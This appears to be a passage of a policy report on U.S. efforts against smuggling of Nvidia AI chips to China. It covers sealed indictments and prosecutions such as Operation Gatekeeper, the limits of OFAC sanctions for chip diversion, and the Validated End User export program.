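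The rule's wording suggests that the purpose of a seal is to get the defendant into court, but it does not list acceptable reasons, and appeals courts have also accepted others, such as protecting a witness or a continuing investigation. Judges usually grant the request without a detailed explanation. Because defendants do not know about the charge, they cannot challenge the seal until after the arrest, when their lawyers can ask the court to dismiss the case by arguing that the seal was improper or lasted too long.

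Sealing matters most when a charge is close to the legal time limit. Prosecutors generally have five years from the crime to bring an ECRA or smuggling charge. An indictment returned by a grand jury within that time meets the deadline, even if it is sealed, but a complaint does not, whether sealed or public. In *United States v. Muse* (1980), the federal appeals court in New York held that a properly sealed indictment was on time even though it was unsealed after the deadline. The defendant can still win a dismissal if the government had no legitimate reason for the secrecy, or if the delay seriously damaged the defense, for example because a key witness died.

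The first advanced chip controls took effect in October 2022, so the five-year limit on bringing charges will start to rule out the oldest violations in October 2027. Prosecutors sometimes have more time. For a conspiracy, the five years generally run from the last act rather than the first. A court can also suspend the period for up to three years while the government waits for evidence from another country, which could help in a case that depends on bank records from Singapore. The period does not run for someone fleeing from justice.

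The 70-day deadline for beginning a trial starts only after the indictment is public and the defendant has appeared in court, so a sealed indictment does not start it. However, the Constitution separately guarantees a speedy trial. In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court threw out a drug charge because eight and a half years had passed between the indictment and the arrest. For about six of those years, the defendant had been living openly in the United States, and the government had failed to look for him. Prosecutors who obtain a sealed indictment therefore need to keep searching for the defendant.

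An indictment is normally unsealed once the defendant is arrested. Prosecutors can also ask the judge to unseal it earlier, or to release a version that hides the names of defendants who are still at large. But the rule does not require them to publish an indictment of someone they never catch. Outsiders cannot count sealed indictments, so a company or its owner may have been indicted even if no charge is public.

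Rule 6(e)(4) covers only indictments. Courts can also seal complaints and guilty pleas under their general power over their own records. Before sealing a plea, they have to weigh the need for secrecy against the public's right to see what happens in court.

### Reasons to keep a charge secret

The clearest reason to seal a charge is that a suspect who doesn't know about it may still travel to a place where he can be arrested. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020, so a suspect who lives in either place and knows about a charge can stay there. In one case, a magistrate judge issued complaints on March 20, 2026. Agents arrested Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, on March 22, and he appeared in court in Northern California the next day. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the case on March 25, when Kelly and English surrendered.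 If it had announced the charges on March 20, Zheng would have had two days to leave.

Secrecy can also help with extradition from countries that have treaties with the United States, such as Thailand and Singapore. U.S. officials can ask local police to arrest a suspect who is passing through, and a public charge might lead the suspect to choose another route. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Exporting chips without a U.S. license may not be a crime in Thailand, so prosecutors who expect to seek extradition have good reason to charge fraud or false paperwork as well.

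Charging documents can also expose people who are helping the investigation. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the sworn statement against Benlin Yuan in the Texas case, relies partly on an employee of Yuan's company. Fox calls the employee "CW-1", but colleagues might recognize this person from the conversations in the document. Unsealing the complaint early could have exposed the witness while Yuan was still free and running the company.

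Goods can disappear even faster than people. A smuggling network that learns of a charge can empty a warehouse or redirect a shipment within hours, while agents may need days to trace the remaining pallets and bank accounts.

### Reasons to make a charge public

Defendants must know the charge before they can answer it, so keeping a case secret for long after an arrest is usually impractical. One arrest can be enough to make a case against several people public. In an older case about chipmaking equipment, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested In U.S. For Alleged Role In Scheme* announced an unsealed indictment of two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, the day after agents arrested Chen in Chicago.

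Prosecutors also want publicity because a charge can deter only people who know about it. Nicholas Ganjei, the U.S. attorney in Houston, said, "This is just the beginning of Operation Gatekeeper," and promised that his district's prosecutors would find every person or business working to export such technology illegally to U.S. competitors (Click2Houston, 2025).

Public charges also show suppliers what to look for. The Texas documents name SANDKYAN, a brand that agents believe is fake, and describe expensive processors in boxes marked "adapters". They also set out the false stories a buyer told a major server company. A compliance officer can check new orders against these details. A supplier that ignores them will find it harder to claim later that it had no reason for suspicion.

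Sometimes prosecutors publicly name a defendant they have little hope of arresting. They give up the chance of a surprise arrest, but the person can no longer travel safely to countries that work with U.S. police, and banks and business partners may stop dealing with them. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the fugitive in the New York server case, is in that position. The government loses less by announcing a charge if the defendant already knows about the investigation.

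### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas case centers on Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. Hsu founded the company in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he started buying Nvidia chips while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The Wire China reported, based on his plea agreement, that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million.

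The first order was worth $10.8 million and covered 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the customer was in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and the chips traveled from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of wrongdoing, and Lenovo says Hsu deceived it.

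The next buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hsu's company $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the customer. BIS agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta in February.

Hsu then knew that the government had noticed at least one shipment, but he kept buying and began using warehouses around New York. According to O'Neill, agents learned on May 10, 2025 that pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey were bound for China. Two days later they visited the warehouse, with one agent undercover, and saw workers covering Nvidia's labels with SANDKYAN ones. Gong had allegedly hired the workers. The agents quietly removed the chips.

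Because of the secrecy, the intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and one of them offered $1 million to get them back, Fox alleges. They insisted on an inspection before paying. Yuan, who ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped arrange a team of six inspectors and agreed to make sure nobody mentioned China. On May 27, agents watched on surveillance cameras as the team examined the boxes, The Wire China reported. The $1 million arrived in a government-controlled bank account. BIS openly detained the chips when three trucks came for them the next day.

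The network then knew that federal agents had the chips. Fox alleges that Yuan and others responded by devising a false account of the customer to give BIS, hoping to get the chips released. If that is true, the detention led Yuan to create new evidence of willfulness, because someone who believed the export was legal would be unlikely to invent a cover story for it.

Prosecutors kept the court case secret for several months more:

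- **October 10, 2025:** Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The public did not learn of the pleas.
- **November 28:** A magistrate judge in Houston approved a complaint against Yuan for conspiring to violate ECRA. Agents arrested Yuan in Virginia the same day, and the complaint stayed sealed.
- **December 2:** Another magistrate judge approved the sealed complaint against Gong, and agents arrested Gong in New York the next day.
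- **December 8:** The Department of Justice announced the operation and said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

The guilty pleas therefore stayed secret for 59 days. A public plea in October would have warned Yuan and Gong that Hsu had admitted his part, and given Yuan seven weeks to leave before his arrest. Yuan is a Canadian citizen and Gong a Chinese one, so both had another country to go to. The seal on Yuan's complaint may also have kept Gong from being warned, because agents did not arrest him until five days after Yuan. Once both men were in custody, the main reason for secrecy was gone.

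The $160 million figure includes chips that Hsu tried to buy or export but did not deliver. According to Covering Katy, Hsu and his company paid about $53 million, a third of the total. Agents also seized a large quantity of chips, though some of the pallets came from a different supplier. The value of the chips that reached China was probably well below $160 million.

### The Texas case since December 2025

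Hsu stayed free on bond. He faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026. Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty and prepared for a jury trial in Houston.

President Trump helped their defense hours after the December announcement by saying he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Defense lawyers asked for internal records of that decision, and in early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic presidential materials, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not. Prosecutors replied that the records were privileged and that nobody had licensed these exports when they took place.

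The prosecutors have the better argument on the law. A license the government might grant in 2026 does not cover a shipment in 2025. Trump announced the new policy six months after agents detained the chips, so it could not have affected what Yuan and Gong believed during the inspection and the relabeling. But jurors may wonder why a man should go to prison for helping to export a chip that the president has since agreed to sell. Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department supervisor of export cases, told Bloomberg that prosecutors might need a Commerce licensing officer to explain to the jury that the policy had not yet changed.

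Hoyt reversed the order on June 15, the day the trial was due to begin, and postponed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He did not set a new trial date at that point.

### The other prosecutions

The August 2025 California case involves Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, and the company ALX Solutions. They allegedly exported chips without licenses from October 2022 to July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that prosecutors point to payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million in January 2024, and to a falsely labeled shipment in December 2024. Agents searched the company's office and seized both defendants' phones the week before the announcement. The Department of Justice said the phones contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to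 evade U.S. law.

In Florida, prosecutors accuse Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen of conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. All four lived in the United States when agents arrested them, according to the Department of Justice. The group allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut reported that agents stopped two more attempts, one to export ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other to export 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

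The alleged Georgia scheme failed before any chips left the supplier. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them containing controlled chips, and paid more than $20 million toward the order in January 2024. The sale fell through after the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the supposed user in Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The later order for 500 servers also failed.

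The newest of these cases is also the largest alleged scheme outside New York. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that allegedly went to China through other countries with false paperwork. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. Dennis identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and puts the wire payments at $176 million.

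The values and routes in the table below are allegations, except for the parts of the Texas case that Hsu admitted. The last column gives the latest reported step, which may not be the final outcome.

| Case | Defendants | Charged | Made public | Value | Route to China | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (ALX Solutions) | 2 | Complaint, August 2025 | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia | Arrests, August 2025 |
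| Florida | 4 | Indictment, by November 19, 2025 | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments; about 400 A100s exported | Malaysia and Thailand | Arrests, November 2025 |
| Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | 4, including Hao Global | Guilty pleas October 10, 2025; complaints November 28 and December 2 | December 8, 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia and probably Canada | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; trial of Yuan and Gong postponed, June 2026 |
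| Georgia | 3 | Complaints, March 20, 2026 | March 25, 2026 | About $170 million for the larger order; no sale completed | Thailand (planned) | One arrest and two surrenders, March 2026 |
| California (Lui) | 1 | Indictment, by October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | More than $300 million | Malaysia | Arrest, October 1, 2026 |

Convictions may be more common than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not link all of them to specific cases.

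Malaysia appears in four of the five cases and Thailand in two. The November 2026 rule now covers both countries and Singapore, but it does not single out Canada, where relabeled chips in the Texas case allegedly went.

The table lists 14 defendants in five investigations, and the New York server case began with three more, for a total of 17 in six. The Department of Justice (2026) gave the same total on November 17 in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The statement does not list the defendants, but the match suggests that the department counted the company Hao Global as a defendant. Dennis counts eleven people in four cases, leaving out Hao Global and the ALX and Georgia cases. Shao's indictment in New York has since raised the number of defendants to 18.

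Most of the 17 are people who lived in the United States and allegedly bought, repackaged or shipped the chips. None is a Chinese company that ended up with them. Prosecutors have not publicly charged Fortune Global or the Shenzhen company that bought Hsu's first 60 baseboards, although sealed charges could exist.

The joint statement also refers to the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". That description depends on the New York case, where prosecutors describe a $2.5 billion scheme. The other five cases total well under $1 billion, even counting the Georgia order that never shipped and the Texas purchases that Hsu never completed.

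## When can the Treasury use OFAC sanctions against chip diversion?

Prosecutors may never get the managers of Fortune Global, the Hong Kong buyer in the Texas case, into a U.S. courtroom, but OFAC can sanction a foreign company without an arrest if the company's conduct fits an existing sanctions program. Finding a program that fits is the main difficulty, because none of OFAC's main programs was written for people who divert AI chips to China. As of early December 2026, OFAC is not known to have sanctioned anyone for doing so.

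### From a national emergency to a frozen account

Most OFAC sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He then signs an executive order that describes the conduct he wants to punish and lets the Treasury, usually after consulting the State Department, name the people responsible. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades.

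OFAC's investigators build a file on each target from company registries, bank records, other agencies' reports and classified intelligence. The file has to give OFAC reason to believe that the target meets one of the criteria in the executive order, such as giving material support to someone already under sanctions. Lawyers at the Treasury and the Justice Department review the file, and other agencies can object if a designation would disrupt an investigation or a negotiation.

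OFAC then adds the company to the SDN List without warning, because the company could otherwise move its money out of reach in minutes. From that moment, a U.S. bank that holds the company's money, or receives a wire transfer in which the company has an interest, must freeze the funds and report them within ten business days. The company still owns the money but cannot use it without a license from OFAC.

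Americans also may not sell to the company, buy from it or provide it with services. The Entity List is narrower, restricting only what a company can receive. An American AI developer could keep renting computing power from a Malaysian data center whose operator is on the Entity List, but would have to stop if OFAC put the operator on the SDN List. OFAC can fine a business that unknowingly violates sanctions, although a criminal conviction requires willfulness.

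A sanctioned company can ask for the unclassified part of its file and petition OFAC to remove it from the list. OFAC has no deadline for answering.

### Subsidiaries and foreign banks

OFAC's 50 percent rule automatically extends sanctions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by people on the SDN List. International Trade Insights (2025) notes that OFAC adds together the stakes of different listed owners, a method BIS copied in its Affiliates Rule. BIS has suspended its rule, but OFAC's remains in force. If OFAC sanctioned the organizer of a diversion network, every company he openly owned would lose access to dollars the same day, including any he had registered the week before.

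The rule depends on ownership rather than control. If an organizer runs a company but a friend holds the shares, the company escapes the automatic freeze until OFAC finds the connection and names the company. An owner can also take a company outside the rule by selling down to 49 percent, though banks treat this as a warning sign.

OFAC's influence over foreign banks comes from the dollar. When a Singapore company pays a Hong Kong company in dollars, the payment usually passes through a U.S. bank. A foreigner who causes that bank to handle a prohibited payment can be liable too. In 2017, two non-U.S. companies, CSE Global of Singapore and a subsidiary, agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million because the subsidiary had sent dollar payments for Iranian projects through U.S. banks.

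Under some sanctions programs, the Treasury can also penalize foreign banks. In December 2023, President Biden authorized it to cut foreign banks off from the U.S. financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even in currencies other than the dollar. Within weeks, Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, though the payment problems were probably not the only cause. Foreign banks face no comparable threat over AI chips, so a Hong Kong bank that handles a diversion network's payments in yuan faces much less risk from OFAC.

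### How sanctions can trigger an export license requirement

Suppose a dealer in Penang sells U.S.-made network switches to a sanctioned local data center company for ringgit. OFAC's ban may not cover the sale because it involves no Americans or dollars. But the switches are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a U.S. license to supply them to certain parties on the SDN List (15 CFR 744.8).

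The license requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS's *§ 744.8 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* describes the controls as a supplement for transactions that OFAC's regulations do not cover. If OFAC has licensed a transaction, the exporter does not need a second license under this section.

Whether section 744.8 applies depends on the program OFAC used. OFAC tags each name on the list with a program code, and the section has covered 14 of these codes since BIS (2024) published a rule in March 2024. They relate to Russia and Belarus, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, drug trafficking and transnational crime. There is no code for chip diversion or for China.

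Section 744.8 also has a gap for subsidiaries. In answers to exporters' questions, BIS (2024) confirmed that the section applies only to parties named on the SDN List, not to companies that OFAC's 50 percent rule covers automatically. The dealer in Penang could therefore sell the switches to an unlisted subsidiary without a license under this section, unless he had reason to know that the subsidiary was a front for its parent. Egan and colleagues explain that the suspended Affiliates Rule would close this gap too.

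### Which sanctions program fits?

OFAC would need to connect a diversion network to one of its existing programs. The table sets out the likeliest candidates.

| Legal basis | Conduct it covers | Fit with diverting chips to China | Does section 744.8 also apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13382 (2005) | Helping to spread weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them | Possible if the chips went to a weapons program | Yes |
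| Executive Order 13581 (2011) | Significant transnational criminal organizations and their supporters | Arguable for a large smuggling ring | Yes |
| Executive Order 14024 (2021) | Harmful activities of the Russian government, including support for its military industry | Only if the network also supplied Russia | Yes |
| Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Serious cyberattacks from abroad | Poor, because buying chips with false papers is not a cyberattack | No |
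| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (2023) | Significant theft of U.S. trade secrets | Poor, because smugglers buy the chips | No |
| Executive Order 13959 (2020) | Chinese defense and surveillance companies | Allows only a ban on investment | No |

The weapons order would be the most natural choice if OFAC could show where the chips ended up. A laboratory that designs nuclear warheads can use the same processors as a company that trains chatbots, so OFAC would need evidence about the particular user. That evidence would be hard to get because investigators often lose track of chips once they enter China.

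The order on transnational crime depends less on who the final user is. As amended in 2019, it covers groups that engage in a continuing pattern of serious crime across borders and threaten U.S. national security, foreign policy or the economy. OFAC has also used it against groups other than traditional mafias. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* announced sanctions on Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language online marketplace for criminals. A ring that repeatedly smuggled servers and laundered the payments might also qualify. But sanctioning one would be a new use of the order, and a company that had made only one or two illegal purchases would probably fall outside it.

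The president could avoid these problems by signing a new order that makes chip diversion itself a ground for sanctions. He would not need Congress to do this, so the lack of a suitable program is at least as much a policy choice as a legal obstacle.

### The investment ban on Chinese military companies

The Treasury has a program aimed at Chinese technology companies, but it is much weaker. President Trump created it in November 2020 with Executive Order 13959, and President Biden rewrote it in June 2021. It bars Americans from buying or selling the publicly traded securities of companies on a separate OFAC list, which includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The ban does not freeze a company's property or stop Americans from doing business with it, and OFAC's 50 percent rule does not apply.

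Such a ban had little effect on the AI company SenseTime. OFAC listed a SenseTime subsidiary in December 2021, shortly before the group planned to sell shares in Hong Kong. The group postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month. The ban would have even less effect on a small reseller, which has no traded shares.

A separate Treasury program restricts new American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, reported an expansion in October. The expansion could make it harder for a Chinese AI company to raise money, but it does not affect a smuggler who already has a buyer.

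### OFAC's record on chips and electronics

On October 19, 2026, OFAC sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in its closest known action to a chip case. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

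The sanctions covered Ding's startup and its backers. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, had given the startup seed money in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The other three targets were two MiraclePlus funds and a related partnership. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) froze the funds' property, barred them from foreign exchange and bank transfers under U.S. jurisdiction, and allowed time to wind down existing dealings. OFAC put the funds on a separate list for mixed penalties instead of the SDN List, so section 744.8 does not apply to them.

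This case shows that the Treasury is willing to sanction investors in Chinese AI. But the sanctions relied on a law about stolen secrets, and they came nine months after the government won a conviction. OFAC would not have had a conviction to build on against a chip network whose members were all abroad.

In November the government put Megaspeed, which might have seemed a better candidate for the first chip sanctions, on the Entity List instead (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). No OFAC designation is known to have followed by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who oversees OFAC, had pressed the Commerce Department for that listing, according to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance to Flag Nvidia Chip* (2026), an account of CNN's reporting. His decision to push for another department's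 tool suggests that he considered sanctions legally difficult or too drastic, or wanted to keep them in reserve.

In July 2026 Bessent threatened sanctions in a related context, against Chinese companies that make AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). By November 21 he was saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported. He was talking about exports, but nothing in the remark suggests that chip sanctions are coming.

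OFAC has much more experience with networks that supply less advanced electronics to Russia and Iran:

- **Russia, March 31, 2022:** OFAC sanctioned Serniya Engineering, a Moscow company at the center of a network that bought Western electronics for Russia's military and intelligence services. BIS restricted the company too. In December 2022, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of seven people accused of working with the network, and police in Estonia arrested one of them.
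- **Iran, April 1, 2025:** OFAC sanctioned six companies and two people in Iran, the United Arab Emirates and China over parts for Iranian drones. The Justice Department unsealed charges against two Iranians and an Iranian company the same day.
- **Iran, September 29, 2026:** OFAC sanctioned ten people and companies in China, Hong Kong, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye for obtaining weapons and components for Iran's defense ministry.

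In these cases, OFAC had sanctions programs written for the country or the weapons involved. It could sanction a trading company in Hong Kong because the parts went to Iran's military, but it needs another legal basis if the same company sends Nvidia servers to a commercial data center in Shenzhen.

### What sanctions could add

The strongest reason to use sanctions is that they apply to payments, which are often easier to trace than the goods that export rules cover. In several recent cases, prosecutors traced large sums from buyers in Hong Kong and China to American accounts. If OFAC had listed those buyers earlier, American banks would have had to freeze any transfer they could trace to them.

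The buyers could have paid through new companies, just as they can order through new companies when BIS lists an old one. But opening a bank account that can receive millions of dollars takes longer than registering a company, because banks have to ask who owns the company and where the money comes from. Sanctions on a wealthy organizer would also threaten his houses, savings and other businesses.

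The people who finance diversion are another promising target. A lender who advances $50 million for servers may never touch the goods or sign an export form, which makes an ordinary export case harder to bring. OFAC could sanction the lender for material support if the network it financed was already on the SDN List. The MiraclePlus action shows that such sanctions can quickly extend from one small company to the funds behind it.

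Several years ago, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said in CNAS's *The Sanctions Sieve* that when a tool has not stopped the behavior, "you do have to consider using a harsher tool". She cited the U.S. decision to start using SDN listings in the campaign against Iran. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had little trade with the United States to lose, whereas China is one of the largest U.S. trading partners.

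### The danger of sanctioning a large company

Sanctions on a large company can damage the market it supplies. In April 2018, OFAC sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the aluminum producer Rusal. Aluminum prices rose by about 30 percent within two weeks because manufacturers feared losing a major supplier. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to stop dealing with Rusal, and it lifted the sanctions on the company in January 2019 after Deripaska gave up majority ownership of its parent.

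Many Chinese technology companies have even closer ties to the United States. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and American merchants sell through its websites. In November 2026, the government added an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List alongside Megaspeed, but not Alibaba itself, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026). OFAC could also name only a subsidiary, since the 50 percent rule applies to companies that a sanctioned company owns, not to its owners. But if OFAC named Alibaba itself, the freeze would cover every company in which Alibaba held at least half the shares.

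Full sanctions would also contradict the government's licensing policy, because Nvidia would need OFAC's permission to sell H200s even to an approved buyer such as Alibaba.

China has shown that it has the means to retaliate. It agreed to suspend sweeping controls on rare earths in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. On November 9, 2026, it also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Beijing could let either suspension lapse. A 2021 Chinese law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory, so a bank with offices in both countries could face penalties whichever government it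 obeyed.

These risks are a strong reason not to sanction a major Chinese company, but a much weaker reason not to sanction a freight broker or a paymaster. The United States sanctioned MiraclePlus and the Chinese suppliers to Iran during the trade truce, and the U.S. and Chinese governments still extended their suspensions in November.

### Xiaomi and the courts

A sanctioned company has a better chance in court than one on the Entity List, because judges can review OFAC's evidence and reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act. The best-known win by a Chinese company under that law came in a case about the investment ban, when the Defense Department still chose which companies the ban covered.

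In January 2021, the Defense Department labeled the phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. Xiaomi sued. The department had based the label mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for service to the state. In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the investment ban. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the head of a company that made infant formula. The government gave up in May and removed the label.

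The case is a warning about relying on weak evidence more than about sanctions in general. Courts usually defer to OFAC, which can show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees. Deripaska challenged his designation and lost on appeal in 2022. Judges have also upheld newer Defense Department listings of Chinese companies, including the drone maker DJI in 2025.

Judges are less likely to side with OFAC when it stretches its legal powers. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that OFAC could not sanction the self-running software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because the software was not anyone's property. A chip company sanctioned under the weapons or organized crime order could likewise argue that the order was not meant to cover its conduct, even if it had lied to get its servers. A new executive order that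 named chip diversion would remove most of that argument, and OFAC would mainly have to prove what happened to the chips.

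## What is Validated End User status, and does revoking it stop diversion?

Withdrawing Validated End User (VEU) status affects only companies that applied for it and received it, while the Entity List, sanctions and criminal charges can also be used against people who never applied to the U.S. government for anything. There is no public record of a chip diversion network obtaining VEU status.

A chip factory in China may buy controlled equipment from dozens of suppliers, each of which would normally need its own license. Once the factory is a validated end user, any exporter can ship it the items on the factory's approved list as soon as the exporter receives an order, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*.

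### How a company gets the status and keeps it

BIS created the program in 2007. The original form, now called General VEU, covers companies in China and India. A company can apply itself, or an exporter that wants to supply it can apply on its behalf, according to BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, which sets out section 748.15 of the EAR as of late 2024. The application lists the items the company wants to receive. It must also give every name under which the company does business, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*.

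The End-User Review Committee looks at how the company has used controlled goods and whether it has obeyed U.S. export rules. It also considers the company's plan for protecting technology, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion of computing resources. Officials may want to visit the site before they decide. Because the committee also weighs the host country's export controls, a careful company may have trouble getting approved if those controls are weak. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but can remove one by majority vote.

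A company that is refused Validated End User status faces no new license requirement, and its suppliers can apply for licenses as before.

An approved company may use the goods only at its own facility or one it effectively controls, and it needs BIS's permission to pass them on. In China the use must also be civilian. Before the first shipment, the exporter must get the company's written certification about how it will use the goods. The exporter also has to notify the company in writing of what it is sending. This makes it harder for a smuggler to put an approved company's name on false paperwork, because the real company would receive a notice about goods it never ordered. (The safeguard fails if the exporter is in on the scheme.)

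After applying, a company must promptly tell BIS about any material change to the facts in its application, such as a new owner. BIS reviews records periodically and can ask to inspect them on site. The committee can change, suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part. Section 748.15 sets no standard of proof for these decisions, and the committee does not have to find that the company broke any rule.

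### The version for data centers

In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a second form of the status, for data centers abroad. The table compares the two forms under the rules in force that month.

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Where the holder can be | China or India | Any country where advanced AI chips need a license, except countries in group D:5, such as China |
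| What it can receive | Items the committee has approved for that company | Controlled items needed for a data center, except military items in the "600 series" |
| Moving goods within the country | Only as BIS authorizes | Only to another approved site of the same company |
| Regular reports | Yearly, from companies that reexport goods to the holder | Every six months, from those companies and from the data center itself |

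The data center's own reports help most against diversion. They must list the eligible items in its inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it. They must also name current customers and describe what those customers do with the computing power. A factory with General VEU status files no such regular report. BIS would have learned from the customer list about Chinese companies renting chips remotely two years before it began to require licenses for such rentals.

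BIS also wanted assurances from the host government, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Alan Estevez, then head of the agency, promised in a BIS announcement that the program would "rigorously vet applicants".

No data center is publicly known to have received Validated End User status. Approval would be hard to hide for long, because section 748.15 limits the benefit to companies named in a published supplement to the regulations. One likely reason none is listed is that BIS replaced the program about three months after creating it, then declined to enforce the replacement.

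That replacement came with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule split the data center authorization in two. "Universal" VEU status, open to companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single approval. "National" VEU status was open to a wider group of companies but allowed them to build only in specified locations.

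In preparation, a Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, gave exporters separate codes for shipments to each kind of data center, but the codes don't show that anyone qualified to use them. BIS gave up on the rule in May 2025, yet the two-part scheme was still in the regulations in August 2026, so a company that applied in between would have prepared a costly application for a program the agency had abandoned. The guidelines for universal and national VEUs, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, called for a credible plan or a track record on security, export compliance and human rights.

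### What the November 2026 rule changed

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the VEU program. The rescission probably ended the split between universal and national VEUs and restored the single data center authorization of October 2024. This is not certain, because Morrison Foerster says BIS removed "most of" the Diffusion Rule.

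If the 2024 terms apply, the new rule also makes the status useful in fewer places. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would have made a standing approval valuable almost everywhere. Without that requirement, a data center in a country such as France has little reason to apply, and neither does an Emirati company in the United Arab Emirates.

In Malaysia and the other four countries the November rule singled out, however, a local cloud company might want VEU status so that its suppliers would not have to apply for a license for every order. The program's first data centers could therefore be in the countries where BIS is most worried about diversion, though BIS has not announced any plan to use the program that way.

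### The 2025 revocations

All the recent revocations concerned factories in China that make chips, not data centers that use them. In 2023, the Biden administration expanded the status for Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with large memory chip plants in China. This let them keep receiving American chipmaking equipment after the United States restricted it for most of China's advanced factories.

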